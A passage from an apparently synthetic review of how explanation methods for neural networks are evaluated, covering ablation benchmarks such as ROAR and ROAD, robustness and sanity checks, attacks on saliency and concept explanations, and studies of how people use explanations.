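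An artificial test in Hooker and colleagues' paper shows the same difference between the two networks. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the 12 useless inputs, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They draw a different lesson from this result, concluding that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking.

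But in their data all 16 inputs also share a large random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 "useless" inputs to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four, and the least-squares model they trained will generally do so. The original model therefore did depend on those inputs, as the deletion test indicated. ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them, but this is a fact about the data. Anyone who wants an explanation of a particular classifier needs to know what that classifier depends on.

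### Leaking masks and ROAD

ROAR can also give a good heat map a poor score, because it replaces all the removed pixels with the same colour and the new network can detect where they were. Suppose the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heat map marks the object and ROAR blanks it out, but the new network can still answer from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, which ROAR treats as evidence that the map is bad.

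This example comes from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), which also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers trained a network on only the masks, the black-and-white patterns that record which pixels a method would remove. With the most revealing masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

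They analyse the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For class C, mask M and altered image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, which the third term can offset. But when the holes have a fixed colour, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask.

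This may partly explain why the basic methods did worse than random removal in ROAR. A mask made from a heat map can trace the object's outline and so reveal information about its class, which a random mask does not.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels less conspicuous by replacing each with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel have weights of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, all the missing values are calculated together. ROAD ranked methods similarly with and without retraining (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the order of removal), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

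They also checked whether removing the most important pixels first ranked the methods in the same order as removing the least important first. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, which means essentially no agreement. With the new filling it rose to 0.61. The results were clearly more consistent, but this doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

Changing the filling can also change which methods look good. ROAD ranked four variants of integrated gradients, from best to worst, as ordinary SmoothGrad, the unmodified method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results at 90% removal, the order was reversed. The images and networks also differed, so the filling may not be the whole cause.

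### Why blurry maps score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2026; first version 2023) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps, even when the blur has nothing to do with the model.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let A be a heat map, Ã the same map after blurring, X the image, and Z the model together with the explanation method. If the blurring uses nothing except the map itself, then

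I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, the blurred map contains no more information about the model than the original map. If it still gets a better ROAR score, then a better score does not prove that a map contains more information about the model.

They prove that this can happen with an image of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the colour of the first pixel. The original map marks the first or the second pixel, depending on the model. ROAR removes the marked pixel, so in half the cases the image still shows the label. If every map is replaced with one that always marks the first pixel, ROAR always removes the label and the score is perfect, even though the new map contains no information about the model.

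Song and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by applying two simple kinds of smoothing to nine types of map, on three image collections and at three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons for each kind. Under ROAR, the two kinds improved the score in 74 and 76 comparisons, and under ROAD in 76 and 78. Some of the differences were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse because they come from a late layer of the network.

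These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theorem is about information, while a benchmark scores how a heat map ranks the pixels. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings discards information, but the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. Blurring a noisy heat map might similarly improve its ranking, in which case the better score would be justified.

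Their comparison of two random masks does not have this weakness. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. The retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and only 28.15% with the rectangle. Neither mask depends on a model, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the shape of the masks. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so scattered holes leave most of the bird visible, while a rectangle can remove it entirely.

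The same thing may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the best-scoring methods in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Song and colleagues also found that the smoothness of a method's maps predicted most of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods (R² between 0.82 and 0.95). They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, rather than abandoning these benchmarks.

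### A model that uses only brightness

Correcting for blur and choosing better replacements for removed parts of the input might fix ablation benchmarks for saliency maps, but would not help with concepts that have no location. A hypothetical model illustrates why.

Suppose a model classifies greyscale images of 10,000 pixels as "day" or "night". Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score is the average:

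f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀) / 10,000

The model outputs "day" if the score is above 0.5. The gradient with respect to each pixel is 1/10,000, so the gradient map is a uniform grey and any ranking of the pixels is arbitrary.

If a day image has an average brightness of 0.60, replacing an arbitrary tenth of its pixels with the dataset mean of 0.50 lowers the average to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59, assuming those pixels are about as bright as the rest. Replacing nine tenths lowers it to 0.51, and the model still outputs "day". The same replacement raises the average of a night image from 0.40 to 0.49, and the model still outputs "night". Accuracy barely changes, with or without retraining, so the map scores the same as a random one. ROAD's filling has even less effect because it copies neighbouring pixels, which roughly preserves the average.

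Yet the explanation "the score is the brightness" is complete, because it predicts the output for every possible image. One edit is enough to check it. Darkening the whole day image by 0.15 lowers the score to 0.45 and changes the answer to "night", which removing 9,000 pixels did not do.

Some saliency methods would score better than random here. For example, a map that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value would rank the brightest pixels first, and removing those lowers the average faster than removing random ones. But the map would highlight the sky or a white wall, and a user would probably conclude that the model looks for skies or walls, so the map would be more misleading than a random one despite its better score.

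In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested two ablation benchmarks, ROAR and ROAD, on generated data with 64 inputs. One class centred on +1 in every input and the other on −1, so the classes differed by a uniform shift, much like a change in brightness. The gradient of a trained network pointed in the correct direction. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into it, both benchmarks gave the noisy directions the same score as the correct one. Any remaining input was enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy fell only when all the relevant inputs had been removed.

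Park and colleagues blame the choice of pixels as the unit of removal. The same images could be stored as one number for average brightness and 9,999 numbers for the differences between pixels. Removing the brightness number alone would then ruin the day-and-night model, even though the model and the images would be the same as before.

Their own benchmark, GOAR, shifts each image against the direction given by the explanation, instead of deleting pixels. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, then makes the shifted image realistic again before retraining. GOAR distinguished good directions from noisy ones in the 64-input experiment, and shifting an image this way is closer to changing a concept than deleting pixels is. But a direction in pixel space still has no name, and Park and colleagues admit that the diffusion model is slow and can fail to remove some artefacts. Junghoon Seo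 is an author of both GOAR and the critique of blurriness, so the two criticisms of ROAR do not come from independent groups.

Samek and colleagues noted as early as 2015 that the evidence for a class "does not need to be localized", since overall image statistics can be highly informative. They also found that AOPC rose as a network trained, and suggested that poorly trained networks rely more on such statistics. If they are right, a low AOPC can result from the model rather than from a poor heat map. For example, a classifier that relies on the contrast of the whole slide would have a low AOPC with any heat map, and developers need to catch this kind of classifier.

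### The benchmarks against the five requirements

Ablation benchmarks score only rankings of pixels, so they do not test whether an explanation names a concept a user can act on. If a concept method's output is "contrast", someone must turn it into a heat map before the benchmark can score it.

Ablation benchmarks also do poorly at testing whether a map gets the direction and size of each pixel's importance right. Park and colleagues give the example of two maps that assign importances of (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) to three pixels. If the first two pixels both matter and accuracy falls only after both are removed, the maps get the same score, even though one has the sizes backwards. Discarding the direction can even improve a map's score. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a map, which makes negative values positive, improved the scores of all their basic methods. Srinivas and Fleuret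 chose a version of their method that ignores signs because it suited these benchmarks. That version did badly at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where it matters whether a pixel counts for or against a digit.

Deletion tests can score an explanation of a single image, and ROAR scores a collection of such explanations. Neither can check a statement about the dataset, such as "the classifier relies on contrast across all its cancer cases".

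Ablation benchmarks come closest to testing the requirement that an explanation report no effect where there is none. If a map ranks irrelevant pixels highest, removing those pixels first has little effect, so the map gets a worse score. But the benchmarks include no concepts that the model is known to ignore, and retraining would make such concepts hard to use, because the new network may start to rely on them.

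ROAR checks whether interpretability methods improve on a simpler tool, an edge filter, which is a good idea that many other evaluations could copy. However, it compares only accuracy figures, and no developer or clinician uses the methods to make a decision.

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to test saliency maps, so it would be unfair to blame them for most of this. Their paper, which Been Kim co-wrote, treats concept methods such as her own TCAV as a separate line of research. Pfau and colleagues were right that ROAR does not carry over to concepts.

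### What ablation is good for

Ablation gave researchers a way to test saliency maps, which had previously been judged largely by eye. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) observe that such tests have shown that some convincing maps, and even some methods with solid theory behind them, fail to identify the inputs that contribute to a prediction. A map that cannot beat a random ranking should worry anyone who plans to rely on it. But the order of the methods changed under ROAD, so it is sensible to repeat the test with another way of filling in the removed inputs before rejecting the map.

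Deletion is a natural way to test which parts of an image affect a model's output. Park and colleagues accept removing pixels when the aim is to rank the importance of individual pixels, although they warn that the test still misses differences between maps that mark the same relevant pixels. Suppose a developer suspects that a chest X-ray classifier responds to pacemakers. She can cover the pacemaker and see whether the score for the diagnosis falls. She should also cover an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, since covering any area may disturb the classifier. If the score falls only when she covers the pacemaker, she has good evidence that something in that part of the image matters.

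Deleting a concept from an image may not isolate its effect, even when the concept has a clear location. Blanking out a zebra's stripes also blanks out most of the zebra, so a lower "zebra" score could be due to the missing stripes or the missing animal. To measure the effect of the stripes alone, a researcher would need a picture of the same zebra with a plain coat.

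## What do robustness tests measure, and what do they miss?

In a robustness test, a researcher explains a prediction, changes the input or the model, explains the prediction again, and measures how much the two explanations differ. The explanation should stay the same after a small or irrelevant change to the input, but it should change after the researcher scrambles the model's weights or training labels. The 2021 complaint by Pfau and colleagues covered both kinds of test, along with deliberate attacks on explanations. None of these tests requires knowing the correct explanation, so researchers can run them on almost any model.

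### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their measure comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They apply the idea only in the neighbourhood of one input, because nobody expects very different images to share an explanation. For an input x with explanation e(x), the local Lipschitz measure is

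L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. If a two-pixel image changes from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.54), a distance of 0.05, and its saliency map changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7), a distance of about 0.85, the ratio is about 17. L is the largest such ratio found by searching the neighbourhood. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search covers only real test examples close to x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of L is ideal, and they use L only to compare methods.

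Most methods did badly on the robustness tests. A classifier gave almost the same probability for a photograph of a bull mastiff (0.7308) and a nearly indistinguishable copy (0.7307), yet the two saliency maps were very different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were the least stable. But both gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, so some of the instability may come from the model being explained.

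Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They think it depends on the use. Someone debugging a model wants to see every influence on the output, including noise, while someone studying the subject matter wants only the influences that persist from one input to the next. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, make the same distinction about whether a map should stay stable when the researcher retrains the network on fresh data from the same source. A scientist would like it to. The developer of the tissue classifier would not always want that, because one training run may produce a network that relies on contrast and the next a network that doesn't.

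### Attacks on the explanation

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes an attack that alters a photograph's saliency map without changing the class the network assigns. The attack starts from a correctly classified photograph and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that alters the map most, while keeping each pixel close to its original value. After 300 steps, it selects the version with the most altered map among those that the network still assigns to the original class. The attacker can aim to reduce the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, to move the map's centre of mass, or to concentrate importance in a chosen region. In the paper's examples, the original and altered photographs look the same to people, but the new map highlights parts of the image that nobody would consider relevant.

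The concern is that a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy might choose different places for two nearly identical slides, even though the model classifies both as malignant.

The attack keeps the predicted class the same but not its score, which could drop from 0.95 to 0.55. Ghorbani and colleagues also explain that a network's decision boundary consists of many nearly flat pieces, and that the gradient can turn sharply where two pieces meet. A plain gradient map shows the gradient, so the map after such a turn is as correct as the one before it. In that case the attack has revealed erratic behavior in the model, and a user would be wrong to blame the explanation method.

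Attacks on concept explanations are easier to interpret when they do not change the model or the image it classifies. A CAV depends on two sets of example images, and an attacker can tamper with either. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) reports that small alterations to the concept images significantly changed TCAV results, though the effect depended on the class, concept and layer. Random noise in the concept images also changed the results.

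Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the CAV can depend strongly on the comparison images, those without the concept, whose choice is rather arbitrary. They built an attack that manipulates the CAV to push a class's TCAV score towards 0 or 1. They present it as a worst case, but a small change in the comparison images can be enough to reverse the sign of the derivative. In the earlier two-neuron example, high-contrast images averaged (3, 1), the gradient was (0.4, −2), and the derivative was 0.4. If the comparison images average (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), the difference between the averages becomes (2, 1), or about (0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length one. The derivative is then 0.4 × 0.89 − 2 × 0.45 ≈ −0.54, and contrast appears to lower the cancer score.

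The classifier has not changed, so its true sensitivity to contrast has not changed either, and at least one of the two answers is wrong. This matters to the auditor of a hiring model, because a company that supplies the comparison applications may be able to choose a set that makes the model look insensitive to gender.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of a plain edge detector. To find out which methods depend on the model at all, they devised two tests. (Been Kim is again one of the authors.)

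In the first test, model randomization, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and compares each new map with the original. In the other test, data randomization, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can reach more than 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If the map for a test image looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, the map cannot explain anything the proper network learned about the link between images and labels.

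Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail this way cannot help with debugging.

For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible through several rounds of randomization. But the signs of the pixel scores were soon scrambled, which a person looking at the maps could easily have missed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traces the surviving outline to the multiplication, which copies the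 structure of the input into the map. It also finds that conclusions about images do not directly transfer to text.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may reasonably stay the same even when the network is untrained. In a picture that contains only a handwritten digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight for a trained network, and an untrained one may respond to it too. They designed tasks with two objects in each picture. In one, an espresso might appear beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the check. Their evidence, which consists largely of example maps, shows that a failure can depend on the pictures as well as on the method, but not that guided backpropagation is informative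 on the ordinary photographs where it failed.

Passing the sanity checks is also fairly easy. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modification that compares the gradients for all the classes instead of using only the chosen one. With this change, two existing methods passed, although the paper says only that it "possibly" improves the quality of the maps. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that passing is too weak a condition to help anyone choose between methods.

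Randomization remains a standard check. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) says that it can extend to any type of explanation for which researchers can define a similarity measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a checklist that tells researchers to report at least one randomization test, one faithfulness measure and one stability measure, such as the Lipschitz measure. The faithfulness measures it accepts include ROAR. The checklist is for saliency methods, and it still recommends the tests that Pfau and colleagues considered irrelevant to concepts in 2021.

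### Rotations and other symmetries

In 2023 researchers added a test for changes that are large but should make no difference. If a pathologist turns a slide by 90 degrees, every pixel moves but the tissue is the same, and a well-designed classifier gives the same score. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from models whose output does not change under a set G of such symmetries. A saliency map should then turn with the slide, which they call equivariance. A concept explanation should not change at all, which they call invariance. They measure it as

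Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) × Σ s(e(gx), e(x)), summing over every symmetry g in G

Here gx is the transformed input, |G| is the number of symmetries, and s is the similarity of the two explanations (1 is a perfect match). For concept explanations, s is the share of concepts on which the two agree. Suppose an explanation covers five concepts, and the explanations for the four orientations of a slide agree with the original on five, four, three and four concepts. The similarities are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and the invariance score is their average, 0.8.

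Crabbé and van der Schaar found that concept explanations were reliably invariant only when they used a layer of the network that was itself invariant. At other layers, the classifier that detects the concept could change its output when the image moved. Their remedy, which works for any method, is to compute the explanation for every transformed version of the input and average the results. The average is perfectly invariant by construction, but it is still wrong if all the explanations are wrong in the same way.

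Two features limit what we can learn from the score about semantic uses. It compares explanations that list the concepts present in an image, and such a list can be correct even if the model uses none of them. The test is also valid only for changes that don't affect the model's output. For the tissue classifier, rotation may meet this condition, but a change in contrast does not.

### Stable and empty

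An explanation that never changes has a local Lipschitz measure of zero, the best possible value. No attack on the input can change it, and its invariance score is 1. The method imagined earlier, which always reports that contrast has no effect, would therefore get a perfect score on all three tests.

Smoothing can make a gradient map more stable but less like the original. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on its instability that falls towards zero as the noise increases. They also prove an upper limit on how much the smoothed map can differ from the plain gradient map, and this limit rises with the noise. Their experiments showed the same trade-off.

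Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) give an example with concepts in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. Some self-explaining models compute a few interpretable quantities, or concepts, from the input and then weight them to get the output. One of these, PrototypeDL, compares a handwritten digit with 15 typical digits it has learned. The stability measure for such models depends only on the weights, and PrototypeDL's weights are the same for every image, so it gets a perfect score of zero on every image.

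The comparisons themselves were easy to manipulate. Before the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a typical 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards it was closest to a typical 0, at 0.94, although the network still classified it as a 2. A user would have read that the image was a 2 because it looked like a 0. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a lot if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for these digits. Even so, the perfect score did not reflect how easily the comparisons could be changed, because it measured only the part of the explanation that could not change.

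### When the correct explanation changes

Stability can also be undesirable. Suppose the tissue classifier gives a slide a cancer score of 0.45. Raising the contrast by 3%, a nearly invisible change that Pfau and colleagues used in their own benchmark, increases the score to 0.75. Another 3% increases it only to 0.77, because the classifier's response has levelled off. The true effect of 3% more contrast is therefore +0.30 for the original slide and +0.02 for the altered one.

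The table compares three methods on these invented figures, assuming a distance of 0.1 between the two slides.

| Method | Reported effect, original slide | Reported effect, altered slide | Change in explanation ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | +0.30 | +0.02 | 2.8 |
| Repeats its first answer | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Always reports no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz measure ranks the correct method last. The other two methods tie for first, although one is wrong about the altered slide and the other is wrong about both slides.

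Defenders of stability tests can reply that this pair of slides should not count because the prediction changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the input should change too little to affect the prediction much, but their formula does not include this condition. Ghorbani and colleagues require the predicted class to stay the same, and Zheng and colleagues require the same output. According to *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024), a 2022 proposal by Agarwal and colleagues goes further by accounting for changes in the model's output and internal representation.

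The reply answers much of the objection, but the condition has to be strict. If the two scores had been 0.55 and 0.85, both slides would have counted as cancer, and a rule about the predicted class would have let the pair through. Even identical scores do not guarantee identical effects. Write f for the model's score and Tx for image x with its contrast raised, so that the true effect is f(Tx) − f(x). For two slides x and x′, the difference between the effects is

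[f(Tx) − f(Tx′)] − [f(x) − f(x′)]

Requiring equal predictions makes the second bracket zero. The first can still be large, because the classifier may give the two slides the same prediction now but different predictions once someone raises their contrast. A researcher could run the model on the altered slides to find out how much the explanation should change. But those runs would also give her the true effect of the change in contrast for both slides, so she could score the explanation against it directly.

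Users still need explanations they can reproduce. If a pathologist runs the same method twice on the same slide and classifier, the right answer stays the same, so if the two explanations differ, at least one of them is wrong. TCAV's scores can shift between such runs, as described earlier, and *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reports the same problem. The doctor who gets different explanations for two nearly identical slides also has reason to complain, unless the model really does treat the slides differently, in which case she should distrust the model.

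### What a pass is worth

None of these tests measure whether an explanation names a concept that a user can act on. They can reveal errors in the direction or size of an effect only by exposing contradictions. For example, if contrast appears to raise the cancer score with one set of comparison images and lower it with another, the user can't rely on either result. Matching results could still both be wrong.

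Some of the tests work on single cases, and others could be applied to a summary of the dataset. Average scores can hide failures on individual cases. Wei and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a method's consistency across examples, and show that one saliency method had a respectable average on an ablation test but missed the relevant part of some inputs almost completely. A clinician using such a method could have a patient for whom the explanation fails in this way.

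Randomization comes closest to testing whether a method reports no effect where there is none. A developer could shuffle the diagnoses, retrain the tissue classifier, and check whether the method still reports that contrast raises the cancer score. Pfau and colleagues mention an untrained model as a possible negative control, but they doubt that few false alarms on it would mean few on a trained model. None of the tests involves a decision, so they can't show whether a method improves decisions more than simpler tools do, though the comparison with an edge detector is a useful warning that it may not.

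A method can pass all of these tests and still give a wrong explanation. For example, a method could use the model's weights to seed a random-number generator, draw one number, and report it as the effect of contrast for every image. Its answer changes whenever the weights change, so it passes the randomization tests. For any one model it always reports the same number, so it is also repeatable, stable, invariant and immune to attack. The faithfulness measure required by the 2026 checklist would not catch it either, because the measures listed there evaluate importance scores for individual input elements, and this method doesn't produce such scores.

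Only some of these tests are necessary. An explanation must be able to change when the model changes, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomization check as a necessary condition. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example is a reason to repeat the check on other pictures before rejecting a method. Agreement between repeated runs is necessary for any use, and invariance of the explanation is necessary when the model is exactly invariant. Resistance to attack matters most when someone, such as a company under audit, could gain from a misleading explanation. Stability under small changes to the input is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a correct explanation of the tissue classifier can fail that test and an uninformative one can pass it.

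## Are tests with people a better measure?

Ablation benchmarks and robustness tests leave out the people who read the explanations. Researchers can include them by giving people a task and comparing how well they do it with and without explanations, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations. The value of such a test depends on the task. People could use a concept explanation to predict the model's output, identify what the model relies on, or intervene to change its behaviour. They could also simply say whether they agree with the explanation.

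| Task | Example with the tissue classifier | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Say whether a new slide will score above 0.65 | The classifier's score for that slide |
| Identify | Say which of two classifiers relies on contrast | Checks the researchers have already run on both |
| Intervene | Choose new training images so that the classifier stops relying on contrast | The behaviour of the retrained classifier |
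| Agree | Rate how well the explanation fits medical knowledge | The pathologist's opinion |

A pathologist who predicts that a slide will score above 0.65 is wrong if it scores 0.40. But if she agrees that "irregular nuclei raise the cancer score" when the classifier actually relies on contrast, the test won't reveal her mistake.

### A study of heat maps with 331 people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether saliency maps help people notice a classifier's errors. Each of 320 lay participants saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. Three groups also saw a heat map, and a fifth also saw the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier treated as most similar to the photograph.

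The heat maps came from three methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that maximizes the score for the predicted class. The third method served as a control because it used a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a picture and has no access to the classifier.

About half of the participants worked with ImageNet photographs of all kinds. The others worked with Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds that lay people find hard to tell apart. Everyone saw a short definition of the label and three random examples of the class. Participants answered five practice questions and then 40 real ones, ten of which were checks to weed out careless participants. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning small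 deliberate changes had made the network mislabel them.

| What participants saw besides the label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

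On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest training images than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map, and their results did not differ significantly between the three heat maps. On dogs, they did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the nearest images than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heat maps mark a large part of the dog without singling out a distinguishing feature, and that the nearest images often show a breed almost identical to the true one. On the altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label.

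Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's accuracy on dogs. But the participants did not know the proportion, and a real classifier is wrong much less often.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated results for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs in the original collections. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time. The groups with heat maps beat the rule by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, and the best group reached 88.77%.

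Heat maps did help with ordinary photographs, but one of the maps that helped was the prominent-object map, which contains no information about the classifier. Its benefit therefore cannot have come from a better understanding of the classifier. People who saw this map tended to reject more labels, which made them more accurate whenever the network was wrong. An explanation can thus improve decisions without being at all faithful to the model.

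On unaltered dog photographs, people with heat maps did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.14% of the time. The paper bases its claim that heat maps hurt performance on this result. But people who saw only the model's confidence also did worse than the rule, so part of the drop in accuracy came from involving people who knew little about dog breeds. Only the group shown the nearest training images did better than the rule, at 82.88%.

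A smaller test involved 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used nearest images averaged 76.67% on ImageNet, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. This is some evidence that unfamiliarity with heat maps does not fully explain the lay participants' results, though with so few people, one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the gap.

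The study is five years old and tested explanations of a single image classifier. None of the groups saw a concept explanation. Participants judged whether a label was right, whereas the developer of the tissue classifier needs to know why the network assigned it.

### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common automatic scores could replace a study with people. They computed three scores for each Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation map of the photographs that the network had labelled correctly. All three measure how well a map matches a box that people drew around the object. The simplest, the Pointing Game, tests whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box.

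The correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero (−0.12 to 0.07) in all other cases. Participants often made the right decision even when the heat map missed the object almost entirely.

The study did not include any ablation benchmarks, so its result is not direct evidence about them. The result is also weaker than it appears, because only about two people saw each combination of photograph and explanation. The 161 ImageNet participants answered 30 scored questions each, spread over 450 photographs and five kinds of explanation. With two viewers, the accuracy for a photograph can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a measure this coarse would correlate weakly even with a good score. A fairer test would have many people judge each photograph, or compare many explanation methods by their average results.

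Sample size limits comparisons between methods too. Participants' accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of up to about 8 points, so with 30 people per group, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 1-point difference would take around 500 people per group. Automatic benchmarks can detect differences this small without recruiting participants, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

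Studies of other kinds of data have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite several in which highlighting important words or measurements helped people classify text or predict a medical risk. In another study they cite, on house prices, explanations helped little and sometimes did harm. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations improved the results of people working with an AI because they made people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct. This helps when the model is usually right, but a clinician most needs an explanation when the model is wrong.

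### How often researchers test with people

Most explanation methods are never tested with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126, but the paper says 128.

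The 0.7% is close to a lower bound, because the team did not read the other 18,001 papers. They searched for words such as "human" or "user" closely followed by words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". The abstract of the study by Nguyen and colleagues uses that phrase, and it matches neither this search nor the broader one for papers on explainable AI.

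Other reviews report much higher figures. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers evaluated explanations with users. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) also reports about 20%, possibly based on the same review. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) alone covers 65 user studies, but it concludes that evaluation is too technical and not focused enough on users' needs. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine tenths of the human evaluations, the share would be only 7%. Whether the true figure is 1% or 20%, most papers that propose an explanation method do not test it with people.

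The quality of the tests may matter more than their number. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students even though the intended users were doctors, pilots or security specialists, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues report that many evaluations amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or comparing the new explanation with an obviously bad one. A false explanation could do well on these agreement tasks, so even the 0.7% includes studies that show only that people liked an explanation.

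Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard and compare it to clinical drug trials. The comparison is useful, but it also shows that the choice of outcome matters. A trial that measured only whether patients believed the drug worked would not show that it was effective.

### Predicting the model's output

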